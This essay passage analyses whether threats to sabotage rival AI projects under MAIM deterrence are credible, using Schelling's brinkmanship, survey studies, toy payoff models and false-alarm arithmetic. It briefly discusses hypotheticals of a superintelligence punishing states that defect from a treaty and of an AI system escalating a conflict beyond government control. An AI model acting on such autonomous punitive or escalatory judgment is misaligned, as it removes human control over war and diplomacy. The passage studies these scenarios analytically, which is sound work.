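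In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether the public disapproves more of leaders who make threats and don't carry them out. In his main experiment, about 1,100 American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the president said America would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then sent no troops. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so they differed only in the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read that he had broken a threat.

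Tomz also found that the political penalty for backing down rises with the level of escalation. But Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, interprets the results as showing a larger penalty for backing down after fighting has begun, and no evidence that a president can control its size before then. If so, a president who threatened sabotage could not raise his own penalty by moving forces or repeating the threat more forcefully. He would face roughly the same penalty as for any other broken threat. Sixteen points of disapproval matter to a politician, but many presidents would accept them to avoid a war with a nuclear power.

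*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) tested whether a president who backs down from a threat can limit the loss of public support by explaining why. The survey experiment on Americans varied the president's party and his explanation. Party made little difference, but a president who said that new information had changed his mind lost much less support. This weakens a threat to sabotage AI research, because the case for sabotage rests on intelligence about how autonomous a rival's systems are, and such estimates change constantly. A president who wanted to back down could nearly always find an analyst who now thought the project less dangerous, and the public would have no way to check.

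The evidence on how foreign leaders read such signals is more favorable to Fearon. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented hypothetical crises to roughly ninety current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Public threats and costly military preparations both made the legislators, and a sample of the public, think a state more likely to stand firm. How credible legislators found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their political or military experience. The same public commitment could therefore convince one Chinese or American leader but not the next.

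In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in actual crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give several reasons. Leaders think it imprudent to make threats that clearly commit them. Publics care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader kept his word, and they care about national honour whether or not he made an explicit threat. Threatened authoritarian governments do not seem to reason about democratic publics as the theory requires.

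These findings can be reconciled with Tomz. An experimenter can make an imaginary president issue a clear threat and break it, whereas real presidents choose their words. If they avoid clear threats because they would be punished for breaking one, the historical record will contain few punishments even though the penalty is real. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the experimental tests overall as somewhat mixed. Which explanation is right matters little for MAIM, because a public threat probably produces some k, but a leader who wants to avoid it can usually keep it small.

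### Public red lines

A leader who announces a red line can also reinterpret it, so how firmly he is bound depends on the wording. A rival can read the announcement but can't see how the leader would interpret it under pressure. Schelling advised attaching threats to overt, visible acts, even if the acts are unimportant in themselves. This may mean having to punish people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. Berlin was his example of the problem with a vague commitment. Western troops occupied the western sectors, and the Soviets left those alone. The commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up, the allies chose the interpretation that did not oblige them to knock it down.

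A red line at intelligence recursion looks more like the second case. MIRI worries about "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A laboratory could have a few people approve experiments that AI systems design and carry out, and insist that its research is not fully autonomous. A leader who wanted to avoid a war would be tempted to accept that argument.

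Schelling proposed answering gradual misbehaviour with a threat that is also divided into steps. Someone who means to kick a dog, for example, would face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Small penalties are easier to believe, and the first few let the threatener show that he means the rest. MAIM's escalation ladder is somewhat similar, but it ranks responses by severity without specifying which increment of AI research would trigger each one. The deterrer can therefore skip a rung without clearly breaking its word.

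A government could also draw the line at something easier to see, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. MIRI objects that this kind of reasoning is circular, because MAIM's proponents want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, while the threat needs transparency to work. But a refusal is visible without inspection, so the government would not need transparency to know that the line had been crossed. It might then punish a state that is hiding nothing important. This lowers r in the game, so the deterrer needs a larger k to compensate.

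### Statutes

A law is a public commitment that a leader can't change alone. Schelling noted that an executive negotiating under a legal limit has a firmer position than one free to accept the best available terms, as long as the other side can see that the legislature will not reconvene in time to change the law.

American sanctions law suggests how long such firmness lasts. In 1994 Congress required sanctions on any state outside the recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan tested anyway in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions. The law forced a response but did not deter the tests, and by October, once the threat had lost its purpose, Congress had given Clinton authority to waive many of the sanctions.

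An American statute could perhaps compel sanctions or an end to chip exports in the same way. A statute that compelled a president to order a cyberattack or a missile strike is much harder to imagine. Even the Formosa resolution only authorised the president to use force as he judged necessary. China has gone further on paper. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires that the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. But the leaders in Beijing decide whether those possibilities are exhausted, so the law still leaves them discretion over using force. A law against intelligence recursion would probably have the same weakness.

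### Treaties and collective punishment

In a 2023 op-ed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The signatories would promise one another to carry out the threat, so a government that wanted to back out would have to persuade several partners to release it, like the buyer who bets with many people. Shared enforcement may also reduce s for each member, because the target can't easily retaliate against all of them.

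Each member of an alliance can also wait for another to act. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a signatory stay out of a war without clearly violating the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary". If states would not promise to defend their closest allies automatically, they seem unlikely to promise automatic airstrikes in response to a training run.

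Voters may not punish a leader who breaks a commitment. Chaudoin (2012) ran a survey experiment on trade agreements and found that people with a firm view on trade, for or against, reacted little when their leader broke one. Only people with no opinion cared about the inconsistency. Few voters have a settled opinion on intelligence recursion, so breaking an AI treaty might at first lose a leader more support than breaking a trade deal. But nearly everyone has an opinion about war, and that opinion would outweigh any concern for consistency once enforcing the treaty meant bombing a great power.

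Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposed a different enforcer, the future superintelligence itself. He wants a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a future AI treaty should lose more than they gained by it. He argues that a system that shared ordinary human values would understand treachery, and that if the agreement were public early enough, developers would struggle to keep it out of the system's training data. A state considering defection would then have to worry that its own superintelligence would punish it.

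Such a system would lower the target's expected gain without giving any government a reason to act. In the earlier example, where the target gains 20 if sabotage fails and loses 5 if it works, and each is equally likely, the target races as long as a successful project is worth more than 5 to it. If the system merely took the gain away, the target would stay out only if it thought the chance of this was above 75 percent. If the system also imposed a loss of 20, about 38 percent would be enough. Punishment out of proportion to the gain therefore matters to the argument, because it halves the probability needed to deter the target.

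The weak point is that the defector would build the system meant to enforce the agreement. A government that wanted superintelligence for dominance would want a system that obeyed it, and would probably believe it could build one. Manheim replies that building a system loyal to its makers but indifferent to earlier promises would be self-defeating, because even its makers couldn't trust it. He may be right, but the threat only works if the defector agrees, and the governments most tempted to defect are the least likely to agree. He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally, which seems fair.

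Proposals to concentrate advanced computing power in a few internationally run facilities rely on a more tangible threat, because the body in charge could cut off a defector's access. The state that hosts a facility could still seize it, but a seizure is the kind of overt act that Schelling thought threats should be tied to, and the other members would notice it at once.

### Delegated and automatic responses

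A government could give a cyber command standing orders, modelled on the Norwegian directive, to attack any project that crossed a defined threshold. The officers would have a clear mission and less responsibility than a president for the diplomatic consequences. But the head of government could countermand the orders up to the last moment, and the target would know this. Norway tried to prevent such a reversal by telling officers to disbelieve orders to stop. That makes sense when an invader may have captured the government and be issuing false commands. In a dispute over a foreign data centre, an order to stop would most likely be genuine, and a democracy seems unlikely to tell its officers to ignore it.

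A government could bind itself more tightly by removing people from the decision altogether. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues at the table repeated "automatically". Schelling doubted that a responsible government should depend on such a performance. Reiter concludes that states do not give computers the power to start a war, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not have that power.

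Automatically cutting off supplies is more realistic than attacking automatically. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while the supplier keeps renewing a licence. A state that relied on these chips would lose the use of them if the supplier did nothing, so the supplier wouldn't need the resolve to act, and the state could see this in advance. But the state could break the lock, or the supplier could give in and renew the licence. The method also fails against a state that makes its own chips, as a determined rival would try to do.

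### Why covert sabotage binds poorly

Most of these devices need publicity, which covert sabotage lacks. Schelling wrote that a leader can stake his reputation only if others know what he promised and can see whether he kept the promise. If a government secretly failed to sabotage a project, nobody would know, so its reputation would not suffer. It could also claim that an accident was its own sabotage.

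Schelling describes a threat that was not plausible because nobody could have told afterwards whether it had been carried out. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others, but it had not yet fixed the amounts from which it would add or subtract. A laboratory whose training run disappoints has a similar problem, because it doesn't know how good the model would have been without interference.

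The deterrer can't easily prove that it has the means to carry out its threat. Sabotage software usually depends on a flaw that the target hasn't noticed, so demonstrating it, unlike parading a missile, shows the target where to look. After researchers exposed Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft closed the previously unknown Windows flaws that the worm had used. A government could sacrifice one tool to suggest that it has others, which would be a sunk-cost signal, or it could point to past operations against other targets. The rival would learn that the deterrer is generally competent, but not that it can reach this particular data centre.

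An overt cyberattack, in the middle of the escalation ladder, is the hardest threat to make credible. It is dangerous enough that a leader might hesitate to order it, unlike quiet interference. It also depends on weaknesses in the rival's systems that he can't reveal beforehand, which a missile strike does not. Even if he solemnly promised such an attack in public, the rival could doubt that he was able to carry it out.

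## How does a threat that leaves something to chance work?

Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance" for governments that can't commit themselves to a terrible response. A government makes such a threat by starting something dangerous that it can't be sure of stopping. A rival might believe this threat, though it would not believe a promise to destroy both countries over a data centre. In the sabotage game so far, the risk of war has only given the deterrer a reason to hesitate, but in Schelling's account it also gives the target a reason to back down.

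### The climbers on the slope

In Schelling's best-known illustration, two climbers are roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. If the edge were sharp and the ground firm, neither could frighten the other by standing close to it, since he could always stop in time. But Schelling described the brink as "a curved slope", which gets steeper towards the chasm and is slippery in ways that neither climber can judge exactly. A climber who walks down it may fall even if he tries not to, and pull the other after him. The other therefore has a reason to give in, even though he knows that his opponent wants to live, and the climber who will accept more risk wins the contest.

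In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained the role of chance with a modified game of chess. Suppose that both players lose everything if White's knight and Black's queen have both crossed the middle of the board. Whoever crosses first has nothing to fear, because the other player could follow only by choosing disaster. Now suppose that once both pieces are across, the referee rolls a die, declares a disaster if it shows a one, and otherwise rolls again after every move until one player retreats. The second player can now reasonably cross too, and each waits for the other to retreat.

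Schelling thought governments made such threats more often than they realised, because any limited fight between great powers might grow into a general war. Strategists described the Western troops in Europe as a tripwire that would either set off a general war or fail. Schelling preferred to think of a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of disaster rose as the enemy moved from one to the next. MAIM's escalation ladder can work in the same way. An overt cyberattack sets back the target's work in a data centre by some weeks and also makes war somewhat more likely, and a target that can repair the data centre may worry more about the war.

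A threat of this kind can fail to deter without forcing the threatener to choose between war and lost credibility. A government that threatened certain war faces that choice if the enemy advances anyway. If it had instead threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it would run that risk and probably avoid war. Schelling added that avoiding war doesn't discredit the threat, since surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. But his comparison assumes that everyone knows how many chambers the gun has. When nobody knows the odds of war, each peaceful outcome is some evidence that they were low.

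### Why a random response is not enough

A policy of responding at random is different from a threat that leaves something to chance, and it doesn't solve the commitment problem. Suppose a president announces that if a rival crosses the red line, he will roll a die and order a missile strike on a six. If he rolls a six, he still has to give the order, and he will be as reluctant to give it as he would have been without the die. So if he couldn't bind himself to a certain strike, he can't bind himself to a one-in-six chance of one either.

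Schelling did see a use for threats whose odds the threatener sets, when he can commit himself to a threat but his only weapon is far too big. A man with a grenade who wishes he had tear gas could commit himself to a small chance that the grenade goes off. If the target gains 1 by defying him safely and loses X in the explosion, the target complies once the chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + X). If X is 19, the chance must be above one in twenty. Schelling advised choosing the smallest chance that will work, because a threat can always fail for some unforeseen reason, and the threatener then has to run the risk he set. He also noted that, in this model, a 50 percent chance of a punishment is equivalent to a punishment half the size. Randomising therefore makes a threat smaller, but the threatener must still find a way to commit himself to it.

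A threat that leaves something to chance is credible because the threatener doesn't make the final decision to carry it out. Schelling's ideal device was a small black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner shows the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy complies and that he can't switch it off. Governments have no such device, but Schelling thought their decisions in a crisis were unpredictable enough to have a similar effect. Officials act on false alarms or on delegated authority, and a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room.

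A threat that leaves something to chance creates a risk that the threatener doesn't fully control, whereas a government that says it "may" respond admits that it has kept the decision for itself. Schelling thought it could make sense to keep the enemy guessing, but not about the threatener's motives. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, contrasts uncontrolled risk with Schelling's teenage driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. That driver leaves nothing to chance, and the other must swerve or die. Payne imagines a government that lets an AI system escalate a conflict and can't intervene afterwards. The government would have given up control, as the driver did, but nobody would know in advance what the system would do.

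### How much risk would it take?

The sabotage game can include this danger. Suppose the deterrer is certain the rival project is dangerous, so r is 1 and the deterrer loses the full 30 if it does nothing. Suppose also that any sabotage has probability p of starting a war in which each side loses 200 in total, whatever would otherwise have happened. The other numbers stay the same.

If sabotage works half the time, racing is worth 7.5 to the target on average when there is no war. Including the risk of war, the target expects

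(1 − p) × 7.5 − p × 200.

This is below zero when p is above 7.5 ÷ 207.5, or 3.6 percent. The deterrer, meanwhile, would lose 17 by sabotage without a war, because it pays 2 and still has an even chance of losing 30. Including the risk of war, it expects to lose

(1 − p) × 17 + p × 200,

which is less than 30 as long as p is below 13 ÷ 183, or 7.1 percent. Any risk between 3.6 and 7.1 percent is therefore large enough to deter the target and small enough for the deterrer to accept. At 5 percent, for example, the target expects to lose 2.9 by racing. The deterrer expects to lose about 26 by sabotage and 30 by doing nothing. It could never have threatened certain war, since it would rather lose 30 than 200.

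If sabotage works only a fifth of the time, no level of risk is both high enough to deter the target and low enough for the deterrer to accept. Racing is then worth 15 to the target, so p has to exceed 15 ÷ 215, or 7.0 percent, to deter it. The deterrer would lose 26 by sabotage even without a war, so it will accept a risk of no more than 4 ÷ 174, or 2.3 percent.

| Chance that sabotage works (q) | Target is deterred if p is above | Deterrer acts if p is below | Workable range? |
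|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 11.5% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 7.1% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 7.0% | 2.3% | No |

When sabotage is less likely to work, the target gains more from racing and the deterrer has less reason to run a risk. With these numbers, the range disappears when q falls below about 0.37. A penalty for backing down, from one of the devices for tying one's hands, can restore it. With q at 0.2 and p at 8 percent, the target would stay out if it believed the threat. The deterrer would lose 39.9 by acting and 30 by doing nothing, so a penalty of about 10 makes the threat credible. If the threat then failed, the deterrer would have to run an 8 percent risk of war for sabotage that usually doesn't work. Binding itself is worthwhile for the deterrer only if the threat succeeds at least a quarter of the time.

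The economist Daniel Ellsberg used the same reasoning in lectures on blackmail in 1959. His "critical risk" is the highest chance of disaster that a party will accept rather than concede. Here, the target's critical risk is 3.6 percent when sabotage works half the time. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that the outcome came very close to the brink. Their textbook, *Games of Strategy*, calls the lower limit on the risk the effectiveness condition and the upper limit the acceptability condition.

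The severity of the war matters little if both sides would lose equally. If each would lose 2,000, the workable range would run from 0.37 to 0.66 percent, so a tenth of the risk would have about the same effect. Barry Nalebuff's 1986 paper on the "neutrality of escalation" makes a related argument that more dangerous steps need not change the outcome, because both sides adjust how far they go. A difference between the two sides' losses matters more. If the deterrer would lose 400 and the target only 200, the deterrer would accept a risk of at most 3.4 percent, and no workable range would remain.

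The range also exists only if the deterrer is fairly sure of the danger. With q at 0.5, it disappears when r drops below about 0.59. So a risk of war can't help a government that is held back by its doubts about the rival project.

The risk does help in Rehman and colleagues' case of a state that loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged. If the target loses 5 by staying out, a risk above 6.0 percent deters it even when sabotage works only half the time, and the deterrer would still accept a risk of that size.

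The deterrer must also have no equally effective way to sabotage the project without risking war. If it had one, it would lose 17 by using it, compared with 26 at a 5 percent risk of war, so the target would expect it to choose the safer method. The threat would then be only ordinary sabotage, which doesn't deter this target. On an escalation ladder, the danger of war becomes a believable part of the threat only once the quiet methods have failed.

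Nobody could measure p well enough to aim for a range this narrow. Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation may have been as large as one in 100. If Kennedy and Bundy could differ this much after sitting in the same meetings, a deterrer and a target in different capitals could easily place the same act on opposite sides of the range. Uncertainty about resolve is also a problem, because Robert Powell's models of brinkmanship in the 1980s showed that when neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, the more resolute one sometimes backs down first.

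### Where would the danger come from?

Retaliation is the most obvious source of risk. A target that loses a data centre might attack the deterrer's power grid, and the deterrer would then have to decide how to answer. Schelling wrote that limited reprisals might taper off or explode. But somebody decides each step. Powell therefore distinguished a "risk model", in which escalation is uncontrolled, from a "punishment model", in which leaders control it. He argued that if leaders are rational and in control, limited attacks stay limited, and nothing is left to chance.

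In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders can keep the choice of whether to escalate and still be unpredictable. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose his temper after a humiliation, or misread why another leader's subordinates acted as they did. An opponent who can't be sure he will behave sensibly has a reason to be careful. This account fits AI sabotage well, because a government that had made superintelligence a national goal would probably take a burning data centre as a humiliation. But it also means that p depends on who is in office and on his mood. Pauly and McDermott explain how emotion could produce the risk, but they don't show how large it is.

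MAIM's proponents work hardest to remove misreading as a source of risk, and their proposals for talks and remote data centres would lower p. That helps a deterrer that is too frightened of war to act, but it can hurt a threat that relies on fear of war. Schelling warned that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it". In the game with q at 0.5, cutting the risk from 5 to 2 percent makes racing worth 3.4 to the target again. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that they don't need the fear, because a modest threat can be enough to push the target towards a safer path. This position is coherent, but a deterrer that makes escalation as unlikely as possible gives up the extra leverage Schelling saw in the risk of escalation.

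Malware can spread beyond its target. Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers outside the Iranian plant it was meant for, and in 2017 the Russian program NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. An American government estimate put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. A deterrer that released similar malware could not be sure whom it would hurt, so the risk is real. But this risk makes a poor threat, because Schelling wanted a danger that the enemy could remove by withdrawing, and malware goes on spreading after a government has agreed to stop its training run.

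Damage to systems shared with the military seems to me the closest match to the slippery slope.

The American Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a contract signed in 2022, so an attack on a commercial data centre could interrupt military work that the attacker knew nothing about. Preparing for sabotage is also dangerous, because an intruder in a cloud provider's network who intends only to spoil a training run looks much like one who is preparing for war. Neither government could rule out accidental escalation, but the target could reduce the risk by giving up the project.

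The combined risk may still be small. States have attacked each other's computers for years without going to war over it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to answer a cyberattack with military force than a conventional attack that did the same damage. If leaders feel the same way, p may be too low for cyber sabotage to frighten a determined target, and only physical strikes would be dangerous enough.

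### Would the target see it?

The target must notice the risk before it can respond. Schelling wrote that a government can't simply announce that yesterday it was 2 percent ready for all-out war and today it is 7 percent. The government has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control.

If sabotage is covert and the target blames its own engineers for a failed training run, the target sees no added danger of war and carries on. The deterrer still runs the risk that someone will discover the operation at a bad moment. In the game with q at 0.5, suppose the true risk is 5 percent and the target believes it is zero. The target races, and the risk raises the deterrer's expected loss from 17 to 26 without giving it any leverage.

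Secrecy can also keep the risk down. The political scientist Austin Carson argued in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival powers often knew about each other's covert interventions and kept quiet, because publicity would have made it harder to stop the fighting from growing. Two governments that treated AI sabotage this way might interfere with each other's projects for years without either becoming very frightened.

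A target might still worry about sabotage that it can't see. Schelling thought that governments don't advertise their own capacity for disastrous mistakes, and that the danger "goes without saying". A government that found one implant in its data centre might wonder what else was there and how its generals would react if they found it first. That worry would give covert sabotage some deterrent effect once part of it was discovered. But the deterrer can't arrange the discovery without giving up secrecy, and it can't control what the target concludes.

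Overt sabotage makes the risk plain and suits a threat against a project that is already running. Schelling argued that a government trying to make someone stop will often have to start the punishment and continue until the other side complies. A small continuing risk of disaster may work for this, whereas certain disaster is useless. He imagined a European country that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary and sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a nuclear warhead that explodes at random. A milder version would be to openly attack the power supply of a rival's data centres until the rival lets inspectors in.

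However, the risk accumulates. If each week of the campaign carried a 1 percent chance of war, the total risk would pass the deterrer's limit of 7.1 percent in the eighth week and reach 41 percent after a year. A deterrer could run such a campaign only if it expected the target to give way within weeks, and a target that understood this would have a reason to wait.

### What do nuclear crises show?

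The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship. Kennedy's naval quarantine created a risk that someone would open fire. Then an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a Soviet crew shot down another over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and warning systems produced false reports of missiles. Pauly and McDermott read the outcome as Schelling would, with Khrushchev less willing than Kennedy to bear the risk. They stress that both leaders still had choices after each accident. Kennedy, for example, chose not to retaliate for the lost plane.

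Not everyone accepts that the leaders were likely to lose control of events. A contribution to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has long doubted this assumption, including for 1914, its most famous example. If he is right, and governments seldom stumble into wars they don't want, then crises are less likely to escalate by accident than Schelling thought, and threats that rely on that risk are less frightening.

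Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested a version of the theory on 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises. He reasoned that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and would therefore accept more risk of one, and he found that such states were more likely to get what they wanted. In the sabotage game, this is the case where war would harm one side more than the other. If Kroenig is right, deterrence of this kind would not be mutual, because the United States, which has far more warheads than China, could more easily use the danger of war against a Chinese project than China could against an American one.

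Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other threats. In a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-15*, describe a stronger finding, that nuclear-armed states coerce less successfully than states without nuclear weapons.

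The two 2013 studies partly address different questions. Kroenig compared the two sides within a nuclear crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states, whether or not a nuclear crisis followed. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's data and called his finding "extremely unrobust" because it changed under reasonable alternative ways of coding and modelling the cases. The reanalysis suggests that the advantage that matters is a secure second strike. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected that Kroenig had not answered the old argument that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other.

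Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps neglect selection effects. States choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose a contest of nerves may back down before a crisis begins, so recorded crises disproportionately involve rivals who both expected to hold out. Threats could be effective in general and still look useless in such a sample.

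*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* offers another reason for the conflicting results.

That 2019 article sorts crises by how much each side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. In brinkmanship, leaders have poor control and would gain little by striking first. They would probably have poor control in a crisis over superintelligence too, but both sides would have reasons to hurry, because the deterrer's sabotage gets less effective as the project advances and the target wants to finish before the attack comes. These governments might therefore not have time to wait, as Schelling's climbers do on the slope.

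Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of their result is more useful for MAIM than the result itself. They argue that coercive threats work best when the threatener could take the disputed thing by force and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well. Sabotage does better, since it can destroy at least part of what the two sides are fighting over, and its quieter forms do the saboteur little harm. Their work therefore supports MAIM's threat to sabotage the project more than any threat of a wider war.

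### Is the AI race itself the gamble?

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth applied Schelling's phrase to the AI race. He compares the United States and China to two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either can make a fire more likely through provocation or miscalculation. Kluth credits the image to Schelling, though it is better known from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it on American television in 1983. The fire here stands for human extinction caused by AI systems that nobody controls. Both countries make it more likely by hurrying, even if neither sabotages the other.

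Kluth is right that the race is a shared gamble whose outcome no government fully controls, but it is less clear that this gives anyone leverage. Schelling's climber steps onto the slope to make the other give in, whereas governments race to win, and the danger is a by-product. Schelling allowed that a threat could exist without anyone intending it, so the danger might still persuade a rival to stop. But while both climbers can walk away from the edge once one concedes, a government may carry on with AI after its rival drops out, in which case the danger remains.

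Suppose that superintelligence is worth 20 to the government that builds it and −30 to its rival, and that building it has a probability x of causing a disaster worth −200 to each side. A government with no rival would refrain if x were above 9 percent, because 20 × (1 − x) would then be less than 200 × x. But if its rival is going to run the same risk anyway, staying out doesn't prevent the disaster. The government's choice then only affects whether it gains 20 or loses 30 if there is no disaster, so it races however large x is. It would hold back only if its own entry made disaster much more likely, by about 20 percentage points if x were already 10 percent.

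Both governments also have to believe the danger is real. Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of what winning might bring. A leader who thinks his engineers can control superintelligence sees no such danger, and a rival's willingness to take risks will look to him like ordinary competition.

Kluth hopes for a different game, in which the United States and China slow down together and each verifies that the other has done so. The risk would then give each government a reason to agree, since stopping would remove the danger instead of leaving the rival in control of it.

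## What can go wrong when a response cannot be called off?

A government that has bound itself to sabotage any project that crosses its red line will also sabotage a project that only appears to have crossed it. How often this would happen depends on how well outsiders can tell what a laboratory is doing.

### Watching a rival's laboratories

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives several reasons to think that states can't judge a rival's progress very well. MAIM's proponents would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are imperfect guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model built with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly because of better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Progress may also come in spurts that intelligence services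 are too slow to interpret, and it may come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites.

The state under observation can make matters worse. Arnold points out that a government expecting sabotage has good reason to spread false information understating its progress. It may also object to the spying itself, because a spy close enough to judge its progress can also steal its methods.

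Arnold describes two possible mistakes. In the first, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence, and puts its sabotage plans into action, "unless they're already automatically activated". In the second, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence unopposed. An automatic response makes the first mistake harder to correct and does not prevent the second. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side, knowing that the other may attack on suspicion, decides to attack first.

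Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but they blame this, like the risk of war, on the race to superintelligence. I think they are right, but a government chooses whether to make its response automatic, and one that doesn't can spend another week looking at the evidence. In their reply, they defend MAIM as they propose it, with continuing talks between the powers, and not a version in which an alarm automatically triggers the response.

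### How many alarms would be true?

Suppose that over some years a government suspects 1,000 foreign projects, of which 5 percent have crossed its red line. Its intelligence services detect 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 950. That produces 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so an automatic response would hit a project that hadn't crossed the line about two times in three. These figures are invented, and if Arnold is right, 90 percent detection is too optimistic.

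With r at 0.32 and the other numbers as before, ordinary sabotage averts an average loss of 4.8 at a cost of 2. A government that counted only its own losses would still attack after each alarm, even though it expected to be wrong most of the time. A missile strike with a cost of 10 and a 0.8 chance of success averts an average loss of only 7.7, so a government that had bound itself to launch one would be worse off by 2.3 on average each time. Ordinary sabotage would also stop being worthwhile if rivals resented mistaken attacks enough to raise its cost above 4.8.

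The target also has to consider false alarms. In the earlier example, it gains 20 if it races and sabotage fails, loses 5 if it races and sabotage works, and could gain 12 from a slower path. With these rates of detection, the deterrer attacks the slower path by mistake 10 percent of the time. The slower path is then worth 11.15 and racing is worth 8.75, so the target still prefers the slower path. A threat can therefore deter even if it is fairly error-prone.

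But intelligence services look repeatedly. If they reviewed each project every month and made independent mistakes at the same rate, a harmless project would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Even if the deterrer attacked it only once, the slower path would be worth 5.9. The target would then do better to race, which would be worth 7.5 because the deterrer would almost certainly detect it and sabotage would work half the time. Real mistakes would be less independent, since the same misleading evidence would often persist from month to month, but the number of reviews matters as much as the accuracy of each one.

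Alarms also become less reliable when the threat works. If it persuades most governments to stay behind the line, so that only 1 percent of suspected projects have crossed it, just 8 percent of alarms are true. Sabotage then averts 1.25 on average, which is too little to justify it. A government with discretion would start to ignore alarms, and rivals who noticed could cross the line more safely. If the government had to respond to every alarm, its threat would stay credible, but more than nine in ten of its attacks would hit projects that had not crossed the line.

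A second check with the same accuracy would help a great deal:

| Share of suspected projects that crossed the line | True alarms after one check | True alarms after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |

With the second check, the government detects 81 percent of the dangerous projects instead of 90. The check also takes time, and it has to be independent of the first. Nuclear warning systems have checks that are nearly independent. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a set of interviews for the Pentagon, the Soviet general Varfolomei Korobushin said that his side did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first would land. Satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake, but an analyst reading shipping records and one studying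 satellite photographs could both misunderstand the same stockpile of chips. Inspectors inside the building would provide a better second check, if the target let them in.

A false warning of a missile attack becomes clear within half an hour, because no missiles arrive. A government that wrecks a training run may never find out what the model would have been able to do, so it could attack harmless projects for years without learning that it was attacking too readily.

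### What people did with false alarms

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. A president might have had as few as 10 or 12 minutes to decide how to respond to a real attack, according to Michigan Public (2014). Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and stood down.

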